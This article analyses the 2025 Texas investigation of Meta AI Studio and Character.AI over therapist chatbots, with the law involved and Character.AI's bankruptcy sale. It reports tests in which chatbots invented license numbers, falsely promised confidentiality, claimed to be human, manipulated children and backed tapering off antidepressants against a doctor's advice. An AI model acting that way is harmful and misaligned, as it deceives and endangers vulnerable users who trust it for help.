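# The Texas Attorney General's 2025 investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI over mental-health claims

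## The August 2025 investigation and the Texas law behind it

On 18 August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI, two services on which people build and talk to AI chatbots. His office suspected that the services were misleading users, including children, by presenting chatbots as mental-health care. Because this is a consumer-protection investigation, it depends mainly on what users were led to believe about the product, and only indirectly on whether a chatbot can do a therapist's work. The investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and no lawsuit was known to have resulted from it by early December 2026.

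The attorney general is the state's elected chief lawyer. The office's Consumer Protection Division investigates companies and sues them on the state's behalf, and the law firm Brooks Kushman (2024) ranks the division's privacy team among the largest of any state. Under Paxton, a Republican, the division has given technology companies a good deal of attention. In July 2024 Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion over facial-recognition data, which the Texas Attorney General's Office called the largest settlement a single state had ever obtained. A closer precedent for the 2025 investigation is the office's settlement with a company that had allegedly misrepresented how well its generative-AI product for healthcare worked.

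Character.AI, run by Character Technologies, Inc., is built around "characters", which are chatbots with a name, a personality and a description, often written by users. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) describes it as a platform for making digital personalities and simulating human conversation. One user may write a detective and another a psychologist, and strangers can then chat with either. A therapist character is one that presents itself as a therapist, psychologist or similar professional. The user who creates a character writes its description, but the company's language model composes each reply, which complicates the legal question.

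Meta AI Studio, launched in 2024, is a similar tool from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Users build and share their own characters with it. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so that business is an obvious target for the part of the investigation about personal data.

### What the office alleged

The Texas Attorney General's Office announced the investigation in a five-paragraph release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025). It opens by alleging that the platforms may be "misleadingly marketing themselves as mental health tools". Read literally, this concerns the companies' own promotion, but the release cites no advertisement, slogan or app-store listing. Its next paragraph turns to how chatbots present themselves, which is a separate act from the companies' advertising and possibly done by different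 people.

The office also alleged that chatbots "have been shown to impersonate licensed mental health professionals" and that they fabricate qualifications. The second allegation is more specific, because a claimed license or degree is a statement of fact that an investigator can check, whereas "therapist" in a character's name could be a label for a role-play. The office stated both allegations firmly but gave little support for them in the release. It named no character, cited no test and did not separate Meta's conduct from Character.AI's.

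The office's remaining allegation is that chatbots promise confidentiality while the companies' terms of service show that they log and track conversations and use them for targeted advertising and developing their algorithms. Paxton also said that users often receive "recycled, generic responses engineered to align with harvested personal data". It is hard to see how a reply can be both generic and fitted to one user's data, and the release has no example of either.

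The allegations concern "vulnerable individuals, including children", and none depends on a user's age. But the headline and Paxton's own remarks focus mainly on children, and JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025) accordingly described a probe into whether the services had misled children.

The office said it had sent the companies civil investigative demands to find out whether they had broken "Texas consumer protection laws", including laws against fraudulent claims, privacy misrepresentations and the concealment of material data use. The release did not name the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's main consumer-protection statute; its closest reference was the lower-case phrase "deceptive trade practices" in the opening sentence. Treating the investigation as a DTPA case is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

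### The earlier investigation and the SCOPE Act

The release does name one statute, in connection with an investigation already under way. In December 2024, the Texas Attorney General's Office opened inquiries into Character.AI and 14 other companies, including Reddit, Discord and Meta's Instagram, under two privacy laws. The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, a 2023 law, bars covered services from sharing or selling a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission and requires them to give parents control over privacy settings. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act sets notice and consent rules for personal data. The office asserted that both laws apply to minors' use of AI products.

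The December 2024 inquiry is about what companies do with minors' data, while the August 2025 inquiry is mainly about what users of any age were told. They overlap on the promise of confidentiality, which is a claim made to users about how their data is handled. They also overlap in procedure, because the same division enforces the SCOPE Act through a deceptive-trade-practice action.

The SCOPE Act's coverage of chatbot platforms is less certain than the office's statement suggests. With one exception, the Act applies only to services that let users interact socially with other users, create a public or semi-public profile, and post content that other users can see. Sharing a character looks like posting content, but a private chat with a character looks much less like social interaction with other users. The Act also exempts services that mainly provide content generated or selected by the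 company and whose social functions are incidental. A chatbot company could argue that its model generates most of what users read.

Courts have blocked parts of the Act, and a ruling in the summer of 2026 changed which parts are blocked. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Circuit Judge Douglas (2026) wrote for a divided panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas (Mealey's, *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another*, 2026). The panel kept the block on the duty to monitor and filter harmful material that minors might see. It reasoned that the duty would make a company screen and remove other people's posts, so enforcing it would treat the company as their publisher, which the federal law known as Section 230 forbids.

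The court vacated a separate injunction, won by a student group, a teenager, a social-media creator and an advertising agency, that covered three other duties. The judges held that these plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge two of them, the ban on targeted advertising to minors without a verified parent's consent and the duty to try to keep advertisements for unlawful products away from minors. The third was age verification, and the US Supreme Court had already upheld a similar Texas rule in 2025. Douglas did not decide whether the advertising rules are constitutional, so a plaintiff with standing could still challenge them. Neither injunction ever covered the ban on sharing minors' data, the provision most useful against a chatbot company.

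### How a civil investigative demand works

A civil investigative demand (CID) is a written order to hand over documents or answers before any lawsuit is filed. The DTPA, in chapter 17 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, lets the division issue one without going to a judge. Section 17.61 requires only that the division believe someone may hold documents relevant to an investigation of a possible violation, whether or not they are a suspect.

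Each demand must identify the statute and section under investigation, describe the classes of documents requested with reasonable specificity, set a return date and name the officials who will receive the material. If the office used section 17.61 here, Meta and Character Technologies have known since August 2025 which provision the investigation concerns, although the public announcement did not name it.

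The definition of documents includes records, reports, communications, photographs and transcriptions, and the division can demand whatever a party could obtain through discovery in a Texas lawsuit. For a chatbot company, that would plausibly include character descriptions, the hidden instructions given to the model, moderation records and internal messages about therapist characters. Section 17.60 also lets the division require a written statement, under oath if it wishes, and question people under oath.

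A company that objects can ask a Texas district court, for good cause, to extend the deadline or to modify or set aside the demand. It has until the return date or 20 days after service, whichever comes sooner. In March 2026 the Texas Supreme Court ruled on such a challenge from PFLAG, an LGBTQ+ advocacy group. The office wanted documents behind an affidavit the group had filed in litigation over the state's ban on certain treatments for transgender minors, on the theory that medical providers might be deceiving insurers. The court confirmed that recipients may contest these demands, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. But Bloomberg Law's *Child Trans Care Documents Must Be Released, Texas Court Says* (2026) reported that the court unanimously ordered PFLAG to produce the records. A company whose own product is under investigation starts from a weaker position than PFLAG, which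 nobody had accused of deception.

Federal court is now a possible second place to challenge a state's demand for information. Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* explains an April 2026 ruling in which the US Supreme Court let a religious nonprofit challenge New Jersey's demand for donor information in federal court. The ruling may be of limited help to Meta or Character.AI because donor lists are quite different from chat logs and advertising data.

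The recipient has to comply unless it gets a court order in its favor. If it refuses, the division can ask a district court to enforce the demand, and disobeying the court's final order is contempt. Hiding, destroying or falsifying documents to evade a demand is a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in county jail, or both.

The attorney general's office may not disclose the documents that companies produce unless the producer consents or a court orders disclosure for good cause. The office may still use them to enforce the Act, including in court, with a judge's approval where they contain trade secrets. This confidentiality rule does not cover the office's own demands, so it was free to publish the August 2025 civil investigative demands. It did not publish them with its announcement, so their questions and deadlines do not appear there.

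### The case under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act

Section 17.46 makes "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce unlawful and then lists 34 examples. Several fit the allegations:

- causing confusion about the approval or certification of a service (subdivision 2), or about affiliation with or certification by someone else (3);
- representing that a service has approval, characteristics, uses or benefits that it lacks, or that a person has a status the person lacks (5);
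- representing that a service is of a particular standard or quality when it is of another (7);
- failing to disclose known information in order to draw a consumer into a transaction that the consumer would otherwise have refused (24).

Under the list of deceptive practices in section 17.46(b) of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a false claim that a chatbot is licensed falls under item 2, 3 or 5. Describing ordinary chatbot output as therapy falls under item 5 or 7, and using chats for advertising without disclosing it falls under item 24. For any of these claims, the state and a private plaintiff would have to prove rather different things.

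| | Suit by the state (section 17.47) | Suit by a consumer (section 17.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive acts that count | Any, on the list or not | Only those on the list |
| Threshold | Reason to believe a violation has happened or is about to, and a public interest in suing | The plaintiff sought or acquired goods or services "by purchase or lease" |
| Reliance and loss | Neither is an element in the text | Reliance to the consumer's detriment, plus economic loss or mental anguish that the act caused |
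| Before filing | Contact with the company at least 7 days ahead, except in urgent cases | Written notice 60 days ahead |
| Money | Up to $10,000 per violation, and compensation for identifiable people | Economic damages, up to triple if the company acted knowingly |

The purchase requirement matters because people can chat on these platforms without paying. A teenager with a free account may not be a "consumer" under the Act, which makes the attorney general a more plausible plaintiff than the teenager. The state also faces a difficulty, because most of the listed examples concern "goods or services", and the Act defines services as something purchased or leased. But the state can rely on the general ban, since "trade" includes distributing any "thing of value". In suits brought by the state, courts also look, as far as possible, to how the Federal Trade Commission and federal courts have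 read the national ban on deceptive practices.

The remedies also favor the state. A court can grant an injunction even if the company has already stopped, so deleting every therapist character after receiving a civil investigative demand would not end the case. A consumer's signed waiver is no defense against the attorney general, so a company could not rely on a waiver in its terms of service. The law adds a penalty of up to $250,000 if a scheme aimed to take money or property from people aged 65 or over. It has no matching provision for children, despite the release's focus on them, so a court would have to account for their age when weighing how serious the violation was.

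The Act punishes false claims but, with narrow exceptions, does not cover suits for bodily injury, death or mental anguish. A family whose child was harmed would mostly have to sue under other law. The matter could also end without a suit through an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise that a court approves and that does not count as an admission.

### A worked example

Suppose a therapist character displays the line "I am a licensed psychologist and this is confidential" to a user in Houston. The line combines a claim to be licensed with a promise of confidentiality, the two kinds of statement that the Attorney General complains about in the release.

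A character's claim to hold a license is false, since no software holds one. Subdivision 5 has a clause covering false claims about a person's status, but the law defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another group, and a character is none of these. The state would have a stronger argument that the *service* lacks the approval or characteristics claimed for it, or that the character's statement causes confusion about certification.

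The main factual dispute would probably be whether the line is misleading when the screen also carries a disclaimer saying that the character is an AI and not a real or licensed person. The DTPA has no special rule on disclaimers, and the answer could differ from one user to the next. A user who wrote the character knows what it is, but a 13-year-old who found it by searching for help may believe the sentence in the chat over the small print above it, particularly if the character goes on to contradict the disclaimer.

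The meaning of "This is confidential" is harder to determine. It might mean that other users cannot read the chat, which could be true. When a psychologist says it, most people would take it to mean that nobody else will use what they say. The state would cite the terms of service to prove that the company logs chats and uses them commercially, while the company would cite the same terms to show that it had told users. That disclosure helps the company most under subdivision 24, where the state must prove that the company knew the information and withheld it to draw the user in, and less against a claim that the promise itself was false.

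The next question is who made the statement. The language model is not a "person" under the Act, so the statement must be attributed to a human or a company. If the character's creator wrote "licensed psychologist, 20 years in practice" in the description, the company can invoke Section 230 and argue that it merely carried a user's words. If the creator wrote only "kind listener" and the model generated the claim of a license, that defense looks much weaker, because no user supplied the false claim. Many real cases will fall between these two. The DTPA has its own exemption for newspapers, broadcasters and billboard owners that unknowingly carry deceptive advertisements, but it does not list websites. If the company itself promoted the character as a source of therapy, it hardly matters who wrote the chat, because the promotion is the company's own statement.

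The Act sets a maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation but doesn't define "violation". If the character displayed the line in 3,000 conversations with Texans, the maximum would be $10,000 with each deceptive character counted as one violation, or $30 million with each conversation counted separately. Treating the license and the promise of confidentiality as separate deceptions would double both figures. The judge or jury sets the actual amount, up to the maximum, after weighing the seriousness of the violation, any earlier violations, deterrence, the economic effect on the defendant and whether it knew that it was breaking the law. Such a wide range for one character gives both sides reason to settle before a court decides how to count violations.

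### What the 2026 AI law adds

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026, so it cannot have been the basis for the demands sent in August 2025, but it widens what the office can ask for now. Once a consumer complains through an online portal, which the office had to open by September 2026, the attorney general may issue a civil investigative demand for descriptions of a system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. A single complaint is enough, without reasonable suspicion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, with daily fines if the violation continues.

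The law is less useful against therapist characters than those figures suggest. It forbids building or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, along with certain kinds of discrimination and sexual content. None of its prohibitions covers false professional credentials. Healthcare providers must tell patients when they use AI, but the law defines health care services as those provided by a licensed individual, so a character that falsely claims a license appears to fall outside the rule. A company also gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. It is not liable when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, a defense that a platform full of user-made characters would raise.

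## Character.AI: therapist characters, private chats and the bankruptcy sale

Ten weeks before Texas announced its investigation, 22 consumer, privacy and labor groups complained about the same two companies to the attorney general and mental-health licensing boards of every state. Their complaint, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), alleges that Character.AI and Meta AI Studio let therapist characters claim licenses and promise confidentiality. Paxton's office made similar allegations in August. The Texas release does not cite the complaint, which includes details the release lacks, such as the names of characters and transcripts of their replies.

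### What the testers found

The testers found more than sixty therapy-related characters on Character.AI. The most popular, "Therapist", had 46 million interactions and the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioral therapy). In its opening message, the character claimed to have two counseling credentials and a career going back to 1999. When the testers asked for a license number, it replied that professional ethics forbade sharing one.

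Users who create characters write the taglines and greetings, so a user probably wrote the first claims of a license. Character.AI could invoke Section 230 for those claims. The company's model almost certainly generated the excuse about ethics.

The testers also built a "Trauma therapist" and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. The chatbot still claimed to have a North Carolina license, gave the number 5255 and named a state board. The board's lookup tool showed no such license. Because the chatbot contradicted its creator's description, this is the complaint's best evidence against the defense that the company merely passes on users' words. The evidence is weaker because the tester began by sounding glad to have found a licensed therapist, and a model built for role-play tends to accept the user's premise. However, someone who needs help and has misread a profile might ask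 in the same way.

The Federation tested the platform again with the US PIRG Education Fund, another consumer group. For Consumer Federation of America's *No License Required* (2026), they chose five of the most-used generic therapist and psychiatrist characters and had an open-ended conversation about mental health with each. All five falsely insisted that the conversation was confidential, according to Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026). Two eventually supported a user who wanted to come off antidepressants and wrote a personal tapering plan. One urged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. The safeguards weakened as the conversations went on, so a test of a few messages would probably have missed this.

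Both tests are small, and both come from groups that campaign for regulation. They cannot show how often therapist characters make false claims across millions of chats. Texas would not need to know the rate to prove that some characters made false claims, but a court would want some idea of it before setting a penalty.

The 2025 complaint also cites a Stanford University study by Moore and colleagues, who found that language models express stigma toward people with mental-health conditions and respond inappropriately to some common and critical conditions. Their finding is about the quality of the "therapy", which matters less to a deception case than what the characters claimed to be.

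### Fiction and disclaimers

Character.AI's main defense is that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so. The bankruptcy papers, quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), describe the product as an entertainment platform for experiences with "fictional or imagined characters". The disclaimer on "Therapist" read "This is not a real person or licensed professional" and added that nothing in the chat could substitute for professional advice, diagnosis or treatment. A user who read and believed it would be unlikely to think the character held a license.

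The Consumer Federation of America found that Character.AI's disclaimer was in smaller type than the claim to be a licensed therapist, and that the disclaimer disappeared after the first few messages. Character.AI also emailed the testers to say that a therapy character had messaged them, and included a preview of the message but no disclaimer. After the testers stopped chatting, they received emails promoting ten different therapist characters, and the emails were still arriving 18 days later.

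Characters also contradict the notice. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a family advocacy group, ran test accounts posing as children and logged 173 instances of what it classed as emotional manipulation and addiction. In some, characters insisted they were human, made up evidence for it and cast doubt on trusted adults who disagreed. The company still had not fixed the problem in November 2026, when the legal scholar Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, recorded two Character.AI characters claiming to be human when asked directly.

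One of those two was Oscar Wilde. Hardly anyone will believe that Wilde is typing, and a Wilde character who kept saying he wasn't human would be a poor one, so the company has a point when it says that false statements are part of the fiction. That argument is much weaker for a therapist character, because real therapists do work through chat and a user in distress has a practical reason to want the therapist to be real.

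None of these tests measured what users believed. The states opposing the bankruptcy sale say that people told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, but people may confide in something they know is a machine. We can therefore still only infer whether children heed the disclaimer. The tests give good reason to doubt that they do, since the notice is brief and characters contradict it later in the conversation.

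### Confidentiality in the chat and in the policy

The promises of confidentiality are easier to test, because the company's documents describe what it does with chats. When asked whether private information would stay confidential, the "Therapist" character replied that it would, except under a subpoena or similar legal process. A real therapist would mention that exception, and its inclusion makes it harder for the company to argue that "confidential" meant only that other users could not read the chat.

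In May 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups read Character.AI's privacy policy as letting the company use messages to train models, develop products and market its services, and combine them with information from elsewhere. They concluded that the company could also target advertisements and sell the data. Their summary is broader than some of the wording they quote, which covers promoting the company's own services "on- or off-platform". Texas alleged targeted advertising, but would need the company's internal records to show its extent. Under any reading, the policy does not give the conversations the confidentiality they would have with a therapist.

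Character.AI chatbots kept promising confidentiality after the Texas investigation began. Smalley reported that the US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, quoted one in a filing of 27 October 2026, 14 months after the company learned of the investigation. The chatbot called itself a "safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without the user's permission.

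### The limits of the under-18 restriction

Character.AI made its largest change for minors in late 2025. On 29 October, it announced that it would remove open-ended chats for users under 18 from 24 November, a date given in the Kentucky Attorney General's later complaint. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its steps more conservative than those of its peers.

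Minors could still use the platform, including a feature called Stories. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court notice of October 2026 in which a coalition of states listed further gaps in the restriction. It covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, users can get around it, and the company or a buyer could reverse it because it is voluntary. The states added that weak age checks between 2022 and 2025 had probably led the company to file many children's data as adults' data. This became more important when the company promised to leave minors' accounts out of its sale.

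### Kentucky and Pennsylvania go to court

Two states have gone further than Texas. On 8 January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first brought by a state over harm from a chatbot. Coleman alleges violations of Kentucky's consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*. The complaint alleges that the platform exposed children to sexual content, violence, substance abuse and self-harm, and lacked effective age verification, parental controls and filters.

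Kentucky also alleges that Character.AI collected information from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed that use (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). These allegations are close to the privacy half of the Texas investigation. According to the states' notice, Kentucky's was still the only suit by an attorney general against the company in mid-October 2026.

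Pennsylvania's case is closer to the Texas allegation about fake professionals. The state's medical board brought it on 1 May 2026, and Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced it four days later. PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026) reported that a character posing as a psychiatrist had given a fake state license number. The state is using medical licensing rules to try to stop the company's chatbots from posing as doctors and giving medical advice, according to NPR's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026).

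A licensing case avoids some of the argument about disclaimers because it depends more on whether someone claimed to be a doctor without a license than on whether a particular user believed it. But it raises the question of whether a company holds itself out as a doctor when its software does so in a character's voice. Texas could bring a deception case on similar facts without waiting for that question to be resolved. As of the October notice, the licensing claim was still an allegation.

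### From the bankruptcy filing to the auction

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it restructures or sells itself. Character Technologies cited high costs and potential liability from lawsuits. At least seven families had sued it over suicides or mental-health harm. It had also been negotiating with several states over safety and privacy but had not reached an agreement when it filed.

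On 14 October, 40 attorneys general (39 states and the District of Columbia) filed a notice setting out what they would expect of any buyer, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) announced. It was not yet an objection. According to Bot Mutiny, the states wanted:

- age checks that rely on more than a self-declared birthday, and limits on minors' open-ended chats;
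- the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys;
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human;
- a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale, and a bar on training models with chats beyond what users validly agreed to.

The second and third conditions would give Texas much of what a successful case over therapist characters could achieve.

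The notice also cites Kentucky's complaint, which lists more than 21.6 million US accounts through 13 March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. These figures come from the company's own records. The true number of minors is probably higher, because the count excludes later accounts and children who gave an adult's age.

#### Two readings of the privacy policy

Whether the company could sell those chats depends partly on what it had told users. The states argue that an auction would violate the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Smalley reported that the US Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" and found that it also permits the transfer of personal information if the company is sold. The company argues that user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, and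 that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer".

The two passages can be reconciled, because a company may promise not to sell data as a product while reserving the right to transfer it with the whole business. A lawyer might read the policy that way, but a teenager would be much less likely to, particularly after a therapist character had promised to tell nobody. The company also changed the policy on 1 July 2026, when it was already trying to sell its assets. The Trustee's office therefore asked it to put earlier versions on the record and show how it had told users about the changes. If the right to transfer data was new in July, the states' argument would be much stronger for people who had joined earlier.

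The privacy safeguard in bankruptcy law applies only where a company promised not to transfer users' data, according to Bot Mutiny, and Character.AI's policy made no such promise. The court still ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, at the states' urging. The ombudsman's job is to advise the court independently on what a sale would mean for users' privacy (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). The Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data-privacy specialist.

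#### The buyer and the states' objection

Disney had already offered $20 million for a license to some of the technology. On 14 November, Character.AI chose a $10 million opening bid for the platform from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Delaware had registered the LLC one day earlier and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the LLC's financial backer secret.

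Forty-two attorneys general objected to the proposed sale in a filing dated 20 November. They argued that its terms would let the buyer pass the chats on and would not require it to follow Character.AI's privacy policy, honor requests to delete data or limit its use of the chats. The chats come with profiles, internet addresses and risk scores the company assigned to users it flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The coalition asked the court to reject the bidder and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

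It also wanted to exclude the AI models trained on such data, as Jones explains. The company states in its documentation that it trains models on users' interactions, and deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The states cited earlier Federal Trade Commission orders that made WW International, the former Weight Watchers, and the photo app Everalbum destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Rijo (2026) reported in *What the therapist bot heard* that the Consumer Federation of America had raised the same idea in a letter to the judge a week earlier. Deleting the models would remove much of the platform's value to a buyer, so creditors have a strong reason to resist it.

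Judge Brendan Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder after the company identified its backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The Trustee's office and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the bidder's status, according to Giella. They had objected because the bidder was anonymous, so withdrawing did not mean they endorsed the sale.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that the Character.AI Team valued at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2 December 2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license for $20 million. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete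 them around the end of the month.

The announcement also included a concession to the states. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. This would address the most obvious complaint about the sale, but only for minors whom the company has identified. The account of a 14-year-old who signed up as a 20-year-old would presumably transfer as an adult's. The models and adults' conversations with therapist characters also transfer. The announcement does not mention therapist characters or whether the buyer will remove them.

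### What bankruptcy does to a state's case

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits and debt collection against a company, but the federal Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. Courts generally apply this exception to consumer-protection cases, so Texas can keep investigating Character Technologies, sue it, seek an injunction and ask a court to set a penalty. Kentucky and Pennsylvania can rely on the same exception, but no state can collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy.

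To collect a penalty, Texas has to file a claim and wait alongside the other creditors. Government agencies have at least 180 days from the start of the case to file, which gives Texas until about 10 April 2027. The two winning bids total a little over $52 million, and lenders, suppliers, families and other states may all have claims on that money. A DTPA penalty in the tens of millions would therefore go mostly unpaid. If the case became a Chapter 7 liquidation, penalties would rank behind ordinary unsecured debts.

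The company has asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, liability for old chats will probably stay with the bankrupt company while the buyer takes the platform. The buyer would still be liable for its own conduct. For example, if a therapist character said in January 2027 that it had a Texas license, the state could pursue the buyer. The state could also send the buyer a civil investigative demand for older records.

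The states have therefore focused on the terms of the sale. A condition in the judge's order would bind the buyer from the first day, whereas a penalty might recover a few cents on the dollar years later. Texas is not listed in either coalition, but this does not show that Paxton's office has dropped the investigation. A state can file its own claim or objection, or negotiate directly with the company or the buyer.

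## Meta AI Studio: therapist chatbots, the leaked rules and the inquiries in Congress

Meta, unlike Character Technologies, could pay any penalty a Texas court is likely to set. The allegations against the two companies are almost identical, but their products differ in a legally important way. When a user builds a character in AI Studio, Meta's software drafts much of it.

### Building a character

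An AI Studio user starts from a template or types a short description. The tool then generates a name, a tagline and four possible profile pictures, according to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024). It also drafts instructions for the character's identity and behavior. The handbook advises users to rewrite these drafts, but they can apparently leave them unchanged. When a writer quoted by eWeek typed only "Therapist", the tool generated a character called "Mindful Maven", a smiling middle-aged woman.

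The creator decides whether the character is private, open to close friends or open to everyone. Unless it is private, it goes into a review queue, and Meta can reject it under its policies. Any therapist character that strangers could find had therefore presumably passed a review, which makes it harder for Meta to say that it did not know such characters existed. A company does not lose its Section 230 protection by reviewing content, because Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish.

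Meta launched the tool with suggestions such as cooking lessons, Instagram captions and memes (Meta, 2024). A few of its examples were closer to emotional support, including "Sammy The Stress Ball" and a dog that offers affirmations. The handbook also suggests a "personal advice" character for people who want to "vent or get support", but neither the handbook nor the launch examples promise therapy.

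### What journalists found in 2025

Much of the public evidence against Meta comes from 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, published in April 2025. The reporter spent weeks talking to therapist characters on Instagram that the reporter and other users had created. Most of them invented credentials when pressed. When one was told that the user was severely depressed and asked whether it was licensed, it said it was a psychologist with a doctorate and more than ten years' experience. It gave the license number LP94372, offered to help the user look it up, and promised that the conversation was "completely confidential".

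The reporter asked a neutral question, so this is better evidence than the Character.AI test in which the tester sounded glad to have found a licensed therapist. Four Democratic senators (Cory Booker, Alex Padilla, Adam Schiff and Peter Welch) wrote to Meta on 6 June asking it to investigate and limit the deception. Their staff had replicated many of the results, according to 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists*.

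By then Meta had changed the chatbots' safeguards, with mixed results. One character that used to supply fake license numbers now refused, but falsely claimed that it had been practicing on a provisional license that had since expired. A character the reporter had built still sent its license number, and when asked "What qualifies you to help me?" it cited its extensive training. The new refusal seemed to depend on the words "licensed therapist", since a "Mafia CEO" character gave the same scripted answer to a question about its license.

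These characters had a large audience. One therapist character named in the Consumer Federation of America's June complaint had 952,000 messages, 404 Media reported.

Meta did not comment on the record about the senators' letter. After Texas announced its investigation, a Meta spokesperson told Texas Scorecard, a Texas news site, that users see clear disclaimers that an AI generates the answers. The spokesperson added that the AIs "aren't licensed professionals" and that Meta designs its models to direct users to qualified professionals when appropriate.

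The first part of that reply addresses only some of the problem. Users can see from an "AI" label that no human is typing, and most adults will infer that no human license exists either, but the label doesn't show whether the chat is confidential. The second part describes how Meta designed the models to behave, but testers recorded several cases where the models behaved differently.

### Confidential chats and Meta's use of data

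Meta has openly described using chats in ways no therapist would consider confidential. In an October 2023 letter, the company said it was imperative to build models "on data from teens, as well as adults". Markey (2025), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, quoted the letter to Meta and wrote that no legitimate therapist would treat clients' information that way. AI Studio characters also remember personal details by default and can bring them up in later chats, though users can delete those details.

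In August 2025, the Texas office alleged that the companies used chats for targeted advertising. In October, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalize the posts and advertisements they see. Only internal records could show whether Meta was already doing so in August. If it was not, the allegation was wrong about Meta when the office made it and became correct four months later.

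Meta also said it would not use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects to target advertisements. This exception should cover much of what people tell a therapist character, but sensitive material will be hard to separate from the rest. For example, a user who writes "I haven't slept since my divorce" mentions both a health problem and a life event that interests advertisers.

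### The Reason Foundation's objection

*Why is Texas investigating Meta's AI Studio for offering unlicensed therapy?*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, is the most developed defense of Meta. It argues that individual users made the therapist characters with a general creative tool, which Meta supplied but never marketed as a mental-health service, and that Texas is therefore pursuing Meta for what some of its users did.

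The argument about marketing is a good one. The nearest statement to the contrary came on a podcast in spring 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that people without a human therapist would have an AI. He was making a prediction about AI in general, and Texas would need much more to prove that Meta advertised AI Studio as therapy. The attorney general's office has a better case over what the characters said.

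The foundation also argues that nobody can define therapy narrowly enough to police it. It quotes Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI prompt engineer, who says a workable definition would also cover talks with "your priest, bartender or best friend". Mayne is probably right about supportive conversation, but a claim to hold a state license is far easier to recognize. Meta began blocking some of those claims within about two months of the 404 Media report, though the block was crude and caught a Mafia boss character while missing a therapist character. Improving it is an engineering problem that does not require a definition of therapy.

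The foundation's last argument is that holding Meta liable for users' characters might conflict with Section 230.

### Section 230 when the company's model writes the answer

The protection ends where a company is itself responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the content. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, distinguishes between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces it itself. She was commenting on Meta's internal chatbot rules in Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), and acknowledged that the legal question was not yet settled. In AI Studio, a tagline that a user typed is speech that Meta hosts. The license number LP94372 looks like speech that Meta produced, since the chatbot made it up during the conversation. Names and taglines that Meta's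 tool drafted from a single word fall between the two.

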